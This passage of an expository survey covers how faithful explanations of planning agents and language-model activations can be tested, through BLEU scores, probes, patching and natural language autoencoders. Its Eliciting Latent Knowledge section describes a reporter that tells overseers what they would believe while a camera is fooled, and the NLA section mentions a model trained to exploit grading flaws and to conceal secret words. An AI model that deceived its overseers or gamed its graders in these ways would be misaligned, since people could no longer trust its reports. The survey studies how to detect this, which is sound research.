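To test a translation, Barker and Leonetti let the agent carry out the plan and had the narrator describe what happened. They then compared the translation with the narration using BLEU-4, which scores overlap in sequences of one to four words from 0 to 1. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, the scores were high throughout training. In AI2-THOR, a realistic kitchen simulation, they were also good, but lower and more variable during training. Each Crafter training run used only one generated world, so the test doesn't show how well the translator would work in a new one.

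BLEU is also a forgiving measure. Suppose the translation is "the robot picks up the red cup and puts it on the floor", but the robot puts the cup on the table. Of the 13 words, 12 match, as do 11 of 12 pairs, 10 of 11 triples and 9 of 10 sequences of four. The score is the geometric mean of these fractions,

(12/13 × 11/12 × 10/11 × 9/10)^(1/4) ≈ 0.91,

although the sentence is wrong about the one thing the owner of the cup would care about.

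When the outcome is random, a single correct plan can't be expected to match what happens. Barker and Leonetti therefore built a simple grid world in MiniGrid with teleporters that send the agent to one of several places at random. They translated 30 rollouts from each starting point into text and compared how often each destination appeared in the texts with its true probability. They measured the difference using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the true chances are 50–50 and the texts give 60–40, the distance is 0.1.

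They report that the texts matched the true probabilities "somewhat accurately". Part of the remaining difference is unavoidable because the number of samples is limited. With two equally likely destinations and 30 samples, even a perfect world model and translator would be off by about 0.07 on average.

Another experiment in the paper provides stronger evidence, though it was designed for a different purpose. Barker and Leonetti gave the agent a goal in words, such as going to the red key, and rewarded it inside the world model when the translation of its imagined states contained those words. If the translator had often produced "red key" for the wrong states, the agent could have learned to seek those states instead and would then have failed in the real environment. It reached all four tested goals every time. The experiment covers only a few short phrases in one fixed room, but a BLEU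 score alone would not have ruled out that kind of error.

### Telling translation errors from prediction errors

Barker and Leonetti acknowledge that when a translation doesn't match the outcome, they can't tell whether the translator or the world model was wrong. Only a translation error makes the report unfaithful, but a correct translation of a mistaken prediction also scores badly. An unfaithful report can also score well if the two errors cancel out, as when the world model wrongly predicts a slip and the translator writes "I will stay upright".

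Wu and colleagues ran a comparison that helps separate the two. Their system also translates Dreamer's latent states, but it keeps the trained world model frozen and fine-tunes a much larger vision-language model, the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, on descriptions written by hand. A typical description specifies where the gripper touches a cup or a bag of chips. The researchers judged whether each description matched what the robot did and averaged the results over the two objects.

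| Input to the language model | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Latent states computed from the true future | 85% |
| Latent states predicted by the world model | 82% |
| Present observation and planned actions, no world model | 37% |
| Images of the true future (GPT-4o, not fine-tuned) | 52% |
| Images predicted by the world model (GPT-4o, not fine-tuned) | 35% |

When the world model was given the true future and had nothing to predict, 15% of the descriptions were still wrong. Having to predict the future raised the error rate by only three percentage points, so most errors on these tasks seem to have come from encoding the scene or describing it. This estimate is rough because three points amount to only one or two rollouts per task, and the paper gives the number of test rollouts as 30 in one place and 50 in another.

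The 37% in the third row comes from a model fine-tuned on the same data without the world model's predictions. The gap shows that the descriptions depended heavily on the predicted states, and that the language model could not have produced them as accurately from the present scene and the planned movements. (A translator may still add some knowledge of its own.)

Both translators report the plan but give no reasons for it, because a rollout of the chosen route contains no alternative to compare it with. Barker and Leonetti write that explanations concern "the why rather than the what", and present translation as groundwork for explanation.

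Wu and colleagues' full system comes closer to giving a reason, because its language model uses the descriptions to choose between six candidate movements, distilled from 100 proposals. The system succeeded in 80% of trials when asked to serve a cup of water to a guest, and in 80% when told instead that the handle was covered in oil, so the robot should grasp the rim. A classifier trained to pick good plans directly from the latent states fell from 80% to 0%. A sentence such as "I chose the rim because the handle is oily" therefore has some support, since the warning affected the choice. But it explains only the language model's selection. The descriptions don't explain why the robot's original policy proposed those movements.

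### Explaining a policy with separate predictors

If a policy doesn't compare options when it acts, researchers can record during training which rewards favour which actions. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) starts from the problem that expected future reward is a single number. A robot that has learned to avoid stairs has a lower number for actions that lead towards them, but no record that the stairs were the cause.

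They train additional models, called influence predictors, alongside the policy. Each one handles a single source of reward c, such as falling down the stairs or reaching the goal. In their simpler experiment, it learns the quantity

U(sₜ, aₜ) = |rₜ₊₁| + γ max U(sₜ₊₁, a′),

where r is the reward from source c alone, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The absolute value means that U measures the strength of an influence, whether it is good or bad.

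When a user asks why the agent didn't take another action, the system simulates both courses, compares the average influences along them, and produces a sentence such as "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer." For the robot at the fork, one predictor could track slips and another the penalty for distance. If the training reward worked like the score with a penalty of 5 for water, the comparison could show that water accounts for five points of the difference and length for two, a kind of reason that a translated rollout lacks.

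The predictors are not part of the policy, so Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested how closely the two matched. In a small grid world, they subtracted each action's negative influences from its positive ones and picked the action with the highest total. It matched the policy's action 72% of the time, or 76% when a trained classifier combined the influences. Agreement rose to 83% in states where at least one influence was strong, and above 90% when the threshold for a strong influence was raised.

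The formula partly explains why the match isn't closer. Because of the maximum, each predictor values a state as if the agent would then seek that one source of reward. A robot that walks past the stairs and never falls has an expected penalty of zero, but the stairs predictor still gives a high value there because they are easy to reach. "I fear falling" therefore describes how close the danger is, not how likely the robot is to fall under its actual policy.

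In a second experiment, in Crafter, the combined influences differed from the agent's estimates of future reward by only about 3%. This is weak evidence of which features of the scene the policy responds to, because accurate predictors should add up to roughly the agent's estimate whatever those features are. The predictors here learned from the agent's behaviour, and the expected total of several rewards under one policy is the sum of their separate expectations.

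Alabdulkarim and colleagues also asked 81 people to predict the agent's route in the grid world. Of those who read these explanations, 86% were right in both test rounds, compared with 67% who saw the agent's expected rewards as numbers, 63% who saw them as a heat map and 55% who had no explanation. The advantage was statistically significant only over having no explanation. Participants also needed to know which object was dangerous, and only these explanations named it.

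This type of explanation reports which rewards favour the agent's choice over the alternative, but only for sources of reward that the engineers separated in advance. It doesn't identify what the policy responds to. If the robot slipped on wet floors in training and learned to avoid anything shiny, the slip predictor would still attribute the robot's detour to the risk of slipping, and a user would have no warning that the robot will also avoid a dry, freshly polished floor.

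## Does a translation report the planner's state or the translator's guesses?

An explainer that reads a robot's latent state might be able to warn people that the robot avoids shiny floors. But training can also produce an explainer that ignores the latent state and writes what a person would conclude from the scene. The two explainers would write the same sentences in most situations, so people couldn't tell from the sentences which one a robot had.

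*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, analyses this problem using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system has the same structure as a hybrid agent. A predictor, which is a world model, takes camera images and a candidate sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. A search procedure tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted video people would approve of. A reporter connected to the predictor's internal state answers people's questions, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

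People need the reporter because a plan can produce a reassuring video by interfering with the camera. To predict that the video will show a diamond after a thief has tampered with the camera, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. They consider only questions about the outside world, such as where the diamond is, so the reporter has to give an accurate plan report but does not have to give a reason.

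### A fooled camera

People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are confident of the answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond and translates that part into words. If the predictor represents what is at each point (x, y, z), for example, the direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the actions alone.

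Suppose the question is whether the diamond is still in the vault, and there are four plans.

| Outcome of the plan | Video shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it after taping a photo over the lens, with the tape visible | Diamond and tape | No | No | No |
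| A thief takes it after feeding the camera a perfect fake image | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

If people label only the first three plans, both reporters answer every training question correctly, so the score doesn't favour the direct translator. If the training data also includes the fourth plan with the person's mistaken answer, the direct translator matches three of the four labels and the human simulator matches all four, so training favours the human simulator.

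The search procedure makes this more dangerous because it looks for plans that people will approve of. The fourth plan comes with both a good video and a reassuring answer from the human simulator. A more capable search would find such plans more often.

Many explainers learn from similar data. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues trained their driving explainer on sentences from people watching videos, so an explainer that imitated those viewers perfectly would have got a perfect score.

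### Proposed remedies

Christiano and colleagues examined remedies through a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a case where it could still produce a human simulator. One coherent case is enough to defeat a method, however unlikely, because they wanted a method that would work for AI systems of any ability. A method that loses this game might still work for a particular system, such as a delivery robot.

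Some of the proposals improve the training answers. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits one the observers don't think of. A reporter that imitates the observers will get the answer wrong, but one that imitates an ideal observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses, will get it right. The second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

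Another proposal is to have AI assistants teach people more about the world so that they can label harder cases. But a predictor may acquire knowledge much more easily than anyone can explain it. Christiano and colleagues compare a model that predicts how a protein folds with one that can also explain why, which could take far more compute to train.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers searching for the model of the world that would give people the best predictions, and having people adopt it. This could close the gap in knowledge, but the best model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond". People could then use it to predict the video without being able to say where the diamond was.

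Other proposals leave the labels alone and penalise some feature of how the human simulator works.

| What training penalises | Why this might help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | Translating the state of a very large predictor could be even more complex |
| Computing time | A direct translator can reuse the predictor's work | Imitating people may be cheap on the training questions |
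| Reliance on the last steps of the prediction | A human simulator needs the finished video | A reporter may be able to tell early on what people will believe |
| Working with many different predictors | A human simulator needs only the video, so almost any predictor will do | A human simulator could recognise its own predictor and output nonsense for all others |
| Inconsistent answers across similar cases | A human simulator reports tampering only when people would notice it | A reporter could aim to look consistent |

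The third and least obvious failure is that a reporter can answer before the predictor has computed what happens. Suppose a thief first alters the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect it. Once the camera is altered, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will stay or that people will believe so. It would answer "yes" at this point.

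Christiano and colleagues were most hopeful about penalising computing time, because they couldn't rule out a set of training questions on which direct translation would be faster.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews proposals from a later contest, includes the idea of rewarding reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. If two worlds produce identical videos, but the diamond is safe in one and a thief has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond in the other, a human simulator has to give the same answer in both, whereas a direct translator can give different ones. However, a reporter could earn the same reward without answering correctly if its answers depended on some irrelevant hidden detail, such as the time on a clock outside the camera's view.

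The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* sets the narrower goal of distinguishing predictions that the diamond will really stay from predictions that someone will make it appear to stay. People could then reject the suspicious plans even if nobody could translate the rest of the predictor's state.

### Correct answers without the vectors

Experiments on activation verbalisers, language models that describe another network's internal vectors in words, have found something similar to the human simulator. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds. LIT is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about vectors, while Patchscopes inserts a vector into a language model without further training. In a typical task, a target model reads a text that mentions the United States,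 and the verbaliser receives the target's vectors and has to name the country's currency.

As a control, Li and colleagues gave a language model the text instead of the vectors. Over six tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, this control averaged 0.64, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes scored 0.38. With Ministral 8B, the control scored 0.68 and LIT scored 0.61. A correct answer on these tasks is therefore no evidence that the verbaliser found "dollar" in the target's vectors. It could have found only "United States" and supplied the currency from its own training.

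The vectors contain enough information about the input for a translator to answer from that alone. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the vectors, then had an ordinary language model answer from the reconstruction. This did about as well as LIT on most tasks. A robot's explainer could likewise read "water on the left" from the latent state and add "so I avoided it" because that is what usually follows.

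Li and colleagues tested whose knowledge the answers reflected by training target models on biographies of invented people. In one version, each person's country, favourite food and other attributes fitted common associations with the name. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for a control given only the text. In another version, they shuffled the attributes among the people, and LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it was mostly guessing from the names.

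In a third version, the attributes were invented too, and both verbalisers scored zero on all of them, although the target had learned them. This test is very strict, because a verbaliser would have to produce answers it had never encountered. The shuffled version is fairer, since all its answers are ordinary words, and closer to the case of a robot that acts for an unusual reason.

Li and colleagues then trained the verbaliser on the invented world as well, using a larger set of people. LIT averaged 24% over the six attributes, but it averaged 27% when connected to a target that had never learned about these people. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but those guesses would also have come from the verbaliser. A simple probe trained directly on the knowledgeable target's vectors averaged only 25%, so the vectors may not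 have held much readable information about these people.

### From vector to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the language model they wanted to explain. The verbaliser takes a vector h from one layer of the model and writes a text z. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to produce the original vector. Training minimises the average squared error,

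L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average vector. Always guessing the average gives 0 and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. The NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so their squared error was 20% to 40% of what guessing the average would have given.

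The formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained the verbaliser to summarise what the model had just read, then penalised it for drifting far from that style. To check for a private code between the two copies, they paraphrased the texts or translated them into French. Either change lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

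Some of the texts led to discoveries that other methods confirmed. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's texts referred to that language well before the answer began, which made the researchers suspect a fault in the training data. They found training examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

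In another case, Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot, and the translation of its state at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the translation to mention a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's state. The model's rhyme changed to match about half the time. This supports the claim that the state held a plan for the rhyme, and few other explanations of a decision have passed this kind of test.

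But the texts contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA generated the name of a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several points in a passage were more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the texts for themes and check important claims by other means. They could measure accuracy only for claims about the input, because there is no independent record of what the model's internal state represented.

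### Identifying a vector without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a text identifies the right vector. They imagine a text stating that a vector responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with a false one that has a similar effect on the reconstruction, would not change the score.

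Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a deletion test whose results fit this argument. Removing a true claim from a text harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but removing a false claim on the right topic harmed it more than removing an unrelated one. So a false claim can help the reconstruction by being close to the truth. They also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

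Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the difference directly on one publicly released NLA. Denamganaï used the reconstructor to turn two candidate texts into vectors and checked which was closer to the real one. When the other text described a different conversation, the correct text's vector was closer in all 320 comparisons. When the other text was the correct one with a single claim changed, such as trademark to copyright, the correct text's vector was closer only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

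Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's original text was true. But NLAs make many false claims, so some comparisons may have been between two false texts. The judge could be expected to do no better than chance on those, so 60.2% could be too low. However, the judge had advantages that a human reader lacks, because it had trained with the verbaliser and could compare its guess with the real vector. The changed claims were also all about the conversation, so the test doesn't measure how well an NLA would distinguish between two reasons for a decision.

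Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide evidence that NLA texts can be more informative than the input. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, it was more accurate reading NLA descriptions of its own vectors than reading the original text. Here, unlike in the tasks that Li and colleagues examined, the vectors gave the verbaliser an advantage over the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the original text alone than Qwen3-8B did from either source, so a good enough reader could get the information from the text.

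Their results on reasons are less encouraging. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of multiple-choice questions in which a mark had always indicated the right answer, then put the mark next to a wrong one. They removed the mark and asked again to see whether it had caused an error. A judge then read the NLA's text and tried to tell whether the mark had influenced the model. Performance stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and changes to the NLA's design didn't help.

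Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the vectors may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods of reading vectors, including NLAs, predicted the effect of changing a prompt no better than reading the transcript did. This would be a serious limitation if it also held for planners. The explanation "I went right because the left floor was wet" implies that the robot might have chosen differently if the floor had been dry, and the latent state at the moment of choice may not contain that information.

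Longer training doesn't reliably fix this problem. Bazzani and Mossing found that, with more training, NLA texts became worse at revealing the methods behind mathematical answers and the historical period of a book, while reconstruction kept improving.

### From copies to strangers

Both parts of an NLA start as copies of the model they explain, so it can be unclear where a claim comes from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to investigate a model that others had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were graded. That model's training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of those flaws. An AI agent with the NLA sometimes discovered the model's hidden motive without access to that training data, and some of the NLA's texts named the study. The NLA's own training data didn't mention the study, but its starting weights came from the model trained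 on those documents. The name could therefore have come from the vector or from the verbaliser's own weights, as in the experiments with invented people.

An NLA can also explain lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs for four models to such versions. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. The NLAs revealed most of the secret words that the fine-tuned versions had learned to conceal by describing the difference between the original and fine-tuned versions' vectors.

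Li and colleagues tested a more distant pair of models by training a Ministral verbaliser on vectors from Llama. The table compares this verbaliser with a Llama verbaliser given vectors from the same layer, and with Llama given only the text.

| Task | Llama, text only | Llama verbaliser | Ministral verbaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Food's country of origin | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
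| Athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Star's constellation | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

Ministral answers most of these questions correctly when it reads the text, so it failed here because it couldn't interpret Llama's vectors.

In the studies of written self-explanations, by contrast, explanations from outside models kept about nine-tenths of the predictive value of a model's own. The outside models could read the question and the answer. A model therefore seems to have only a small advantage in explaining itself when both models can work from the same text, and a much larger one when the explainer has to interpret vectors.

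A language model that describes a planner resembles the Ministral verbaliser more than it resembles an NLA. A Dreamer agent produces no language, so engineers can't turn a copy of it into a verbaliser. The agent's vectors may also be harder for a language model to interpret than Llama's were for Ministral, because Llama and Ministral learned from similar kinds of text.

All the verbaliser and NLA results above come from language models describing language models. The closest evidence from planners comes from systems that translate a robot's predicted states and a chess engine's activations, which did much better with the planner's vectors than without them. So a language model can learn to read the vectors of a very different network, at least on a narrow set of tasks. Li and colleagues tested Ministral on topics outside its verbaliser training, which may be partly why it failed.

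However, good descriptions of ordinary scenes don't show what a translator would write about a planner with an unusual reason. A test like the one with shuffled biographies would use two robots, one that has learned to avoid water and one that has learned to avoid shiny surfaces. Both would turn away from a wet, shiny floor, but a translator that reads their latent states should give a different reason for each.

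Training such a translator raises the same problem that Christiano and colleagues identified. Someone has to supply example descriptions of the planner's latent state, and the easiest way is to describe the scene. If people write the descriptions, the translator may learn to imitate people. Barker and Leonetti avoided human errors by taking the descriptions for Somniloquy from a simulator's true record, but that record contains what is in the room, which may differ from what the planner represents. If a planner represents glare as water, a translator trained on the record could learn to write "the floor is dry", hiding the error that explains the robot's detour.

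## What must be readable in the planner to check an explanation?

To find out whether an explainer is describing the scene instead of the planner, an engineer has to look inside the planner. The information needed depends on the claim. A record of the planned moves is enough to check "I will turn right", but checking "I turned right because the left corridor scored worse" requires the planner's score for the left corridor, which the robot never entered.

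| Kind of claim | What the engineer has to find | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Intended actions: "I will go right, then straight on" | A stored sequence of future moves | Change the stored moves. The robot should carry out the new ones. |
| Predicted outcome: "I expect to arrive dry" | The state the planner predicts for the end of the route | Compare the sentence with that state, then replace the state with a bad outcome. A planner that relies on the prediction should rate the route lower. |
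| Candidates and their values: "Left scored worse" | Both routes, each with a value, before the choice | Raise the value of left above that of right. The robot should go left. |
| Objective: "I am keeping my wheels dry" | Whatever ranks the outcomes, such as a scoring rule or a value network | Vary water and length separately in the predicted states. Only water should change the ranking. |
| Uncertainty: "I wasn't sure the floor was dry" | A probability, or a spread of predicted outcomes | Make the prediction certain. The stated doubt should disappear, and so should any caution it caused. |

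In a hand-written planner, these are usually named variables that the engineer can look up and change. In a neural network, they may be spread across thousands of numbers or may not exist. Failing to find one is weaker evidence than finding one, because the engineer may have looked in the wrong place.

### Present but not used

The usual tool for this search is a probe, a small model trained to predict a named property from a latent state. A linear probe computes w · z + b from the state z, and training adjusts w and b until the result is high for wet corridors and low for dry ones.

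If the probe works on new corridors, the latent state contains enough information to tell wet from dry, but the rest of the planner may not use it. A world model that learns to predict camera images will probably encode water, because water is visible. A planner that scores corridors by length alone could run on that world model. The probe would still detect the water, but the explanation "I avoided the wet floor" would be false. To show that the planner uses the information, the engineer has to change the water reading, hold everything else fixed and rerun the planner.

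Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, found that the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 often does not use information about obstacles that is present in its visual representation. They built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 8 to 30 m ahead. A linear probe on the visual representation separated the two kinds of scene almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet 58.1% of the planned paths entered the space the obstacle occupied.

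The researchers call the probe's result "availability". They use "action authority" for the effect that changing the hazard has on the path when the other inputs stay the same. To find out which inputs had authority, they took 120 clips of real driving and removed or replaced one input at a time. Removing the car's motion history shifted the planned forward motion roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras, and swapping the written reasoning had the smallest effect of all. In another simulated test, they turned a stopped vehicle 8 m ahead so that it stood across the lane. The share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 m. (Turning the vehicle also changed the image, so they treat this as supporting evidence.)

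The model's trajectory module could produce paths that stop in time. Cercola and colleagues showed this by pushing each step of trajectory generation towards stopping short of the obstacle, using its exact position and leaving the model's weights unchanged. The share of paths that entered the obstacle's space fell to 14.5%, and all of these were cases at 8 m, where there was too little room to stop. They then repeated this using a position estimated from the model's own visual representation. At simulated sites not used to fit this estimate, the share fell from 65.0% to 11.7%, so the model already had most of the information it needed to stop.

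A probe would support the explanation "I am braking for the stopped vehicle", but an intervention supports it only partly. In 24 replayed traffic scenes where the car had to brake to avoid a stopped vehicle, it slowed by about 2 m/s compared with runs in which the vehicle drove on, and it still made contact in 13 of them. "I am slowing for the vehicle" is therefore partly true, but "I will stop before I reach it" is often false. A checker has to judge whether the vehicle affects the car's driving enough to support the particular explanation. The hazards were all simulated, so the contact rates are weak evidence of how often the model would fail on real roads.

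### Plans in Sokoban agents

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several studies have examined an agent called DRC, a recurrent network that learned the game from rewards alone. It has no separate world model or search tree, so any plan it has is somewhere in its activations.

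Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the agent's plan in the network's memory, which holds 32 numbers per layer for each square of the board. They trained linear probes to predict from these numbers whether the agent would later push a box off the square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's own movements. A probe could in principle work out the solution itself, so they also trained probes on the raw board for comparison, and these did far worse. The directions the probes read from memory tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets, and became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before moving.

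To find out whether the agent followed these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long path for a box. The agent normally took the short one. The researchers edited the memory g at selected squares by adding the probe's vector for a class k:

g′ = g + wₖ.

The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short path and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent took the long path for its own movement in 90% to 99% of cases and for pushing the box in 56% to 81%. With random vectors of similar size, the rates were 28% to 34% and 4% to 32%, respectively. This is close to an ideal check of a plan report, because the researchers read the plan, changed it and saw the agent carry out the changed version.

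*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests on difficult standard levels. The results show how much the information present in a single network can differ from the information it uses. F1 measures predictive accuracy, taking into account both missed cases and false alarms.

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Edits that changed the agent's action as intended |
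|---|---|---|
| Direction each box will move | 86.4% | 49.3% |
| Direction the agent will move | 72.3% | 7.1% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2% | 5.5% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% |

An explainer that used the third probe to state which box came next would often be right, even though editing the representation that the probe reads rarely changed what the agent did.

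But a failed edit doesn't prove that the network ignores the information, because the probe may have found the wrong numbers. In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected the network's channels one by one and found that many directly encode movement in one direction. On a more lenient measure that counts a change to any alternative action, editing the channels for the agent's movement succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits based on the earlier probe. They concluded that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

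The follow-up is also relevant to claims about alternatives. The 2024 study found no values attached to separate plans and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by comparing them. In 2025 the researchers built a level with two equally good routes for a box. Both routes first appeared in the channels with similar strength, and then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for the suppression, both routes stayed active. So "I considered both routes" would be a fair description here, even though the agent has no search tree. An accurate explanation of the choice would be that the routes were equally good and a bias in the weights broke the tie.

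The claim "I chose this route because it was shorter" is an even better test case. The DRC agent usually takes the shorter route, and its training reward penalizes every step. Taufeeque and colleagues gave it a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares, and started its memory with both routes partly filled in, each two squares from completion. The agent chose the 13-square route. When they left three squares to fill in on the longer route and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter. The network's channels do not encode the length of a route. It seems to pick whichever route it completes first or, when the two finish at nearly the same time, the one with the stronger activation.

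The explanation "because it was shorter" can be true or false, depending on how a listener takes it. The network normally needs fewer steps to fill in a shorter route, so length does affect the choice, and an engineer who lengthened the route on the board would expect the agent to switch. If the listener takes the explanation to mean "I compared the lengths", it is false, and only the edit to the network's memory shows this. This evidence comes from one specially built level, though the researchers found the same kinds of channels and connections in four other networks they trained separately.

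### Look-ahead in chess networks

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with tree search, but the network also plays well on its own. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the network alone considers future moves. The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't, so a simple rule of thumb is less likely to give the answer.

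For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original board while replacing its activations for one square with those from the changed board, a method called activation patching. They measured the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives it. The square where a piece would land two moves later, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. Patching it in one of the later layers lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. A probe could also predict the later move with 92% accuracy.

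Suppose an explainer outputs "I moved the knight so that the rook can give checkmate". In puzzles like these, the patching result supports the "so that", because the choice of the first move depends on information about the later one. The result wouldn't justify such a sentence in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that this varies greatly with the position.

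Even information that the network uses may not decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move it would have chosen at each one. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Given the first winning move, the network would find the rest. Its look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, and patching showed that it influenced the output. But 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Steering the network away from its bias toward safe play recovered the correct move in 71.7% of cases.

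An explainer that read the middle layers would describe a winning sacrifice that the network then didn't play. An explainer that saw the final move could also be wrong. It might say "I rejected the sacrifice because it led to a worse position," but in 97.0% of these puzzles the network's own value output rates the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move it chose. To check a reason, an engineer has to trace its influence through to the action and look for anything that might have outweighed it.

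Studies of AlphaZero by McGrath and colleagues and by Schut and colleagues looked for chess concepts rather than future moves. Bush and colleagues note that such research has mostly tested whether a network represents a concept, which does not show whether the concept determines a move. Schut and colleagues were also interested in concepts that human players lack. If one of these determined a move, the explainer would have no ordinary chess term for the reason.

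### What MuZero's model represents

MuZero searches over latent states that it has learned. Because its model learns only to predict moves, values and rewards, a latent state need not match a board or a room. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, describes the agent as free to "invent" the internal rules that make its planning most accurate.

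A simplified version of the fork shows how this can make a probe fail. Suppose a model learns only to predict the total cost of a corridor, which is its length in metres plus 5 if the floor is wet. A wet corridor of 12 m and a dry one of 17 m both have a total cost of 17, so the model can give them the same latent state z, containing only the total, without making any error in training. Any probe f then gives the same answer f(z) for both. No probe can tell from z whether the floor is wet, even though wetness affects the cost the planner predicts.

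"I avoided the wet floor" could still be a true reason, because the water raised the cost. To check it, the engineer would have to examine the earlier layers that turn the camera image into the latent state, or change the image itself. MuZero must distinguish more situations than this simple model, since it predicts moves and the reward at each step as well as overall value. It can still merge situations that people would describe differently, as long as they call for the same predictions.

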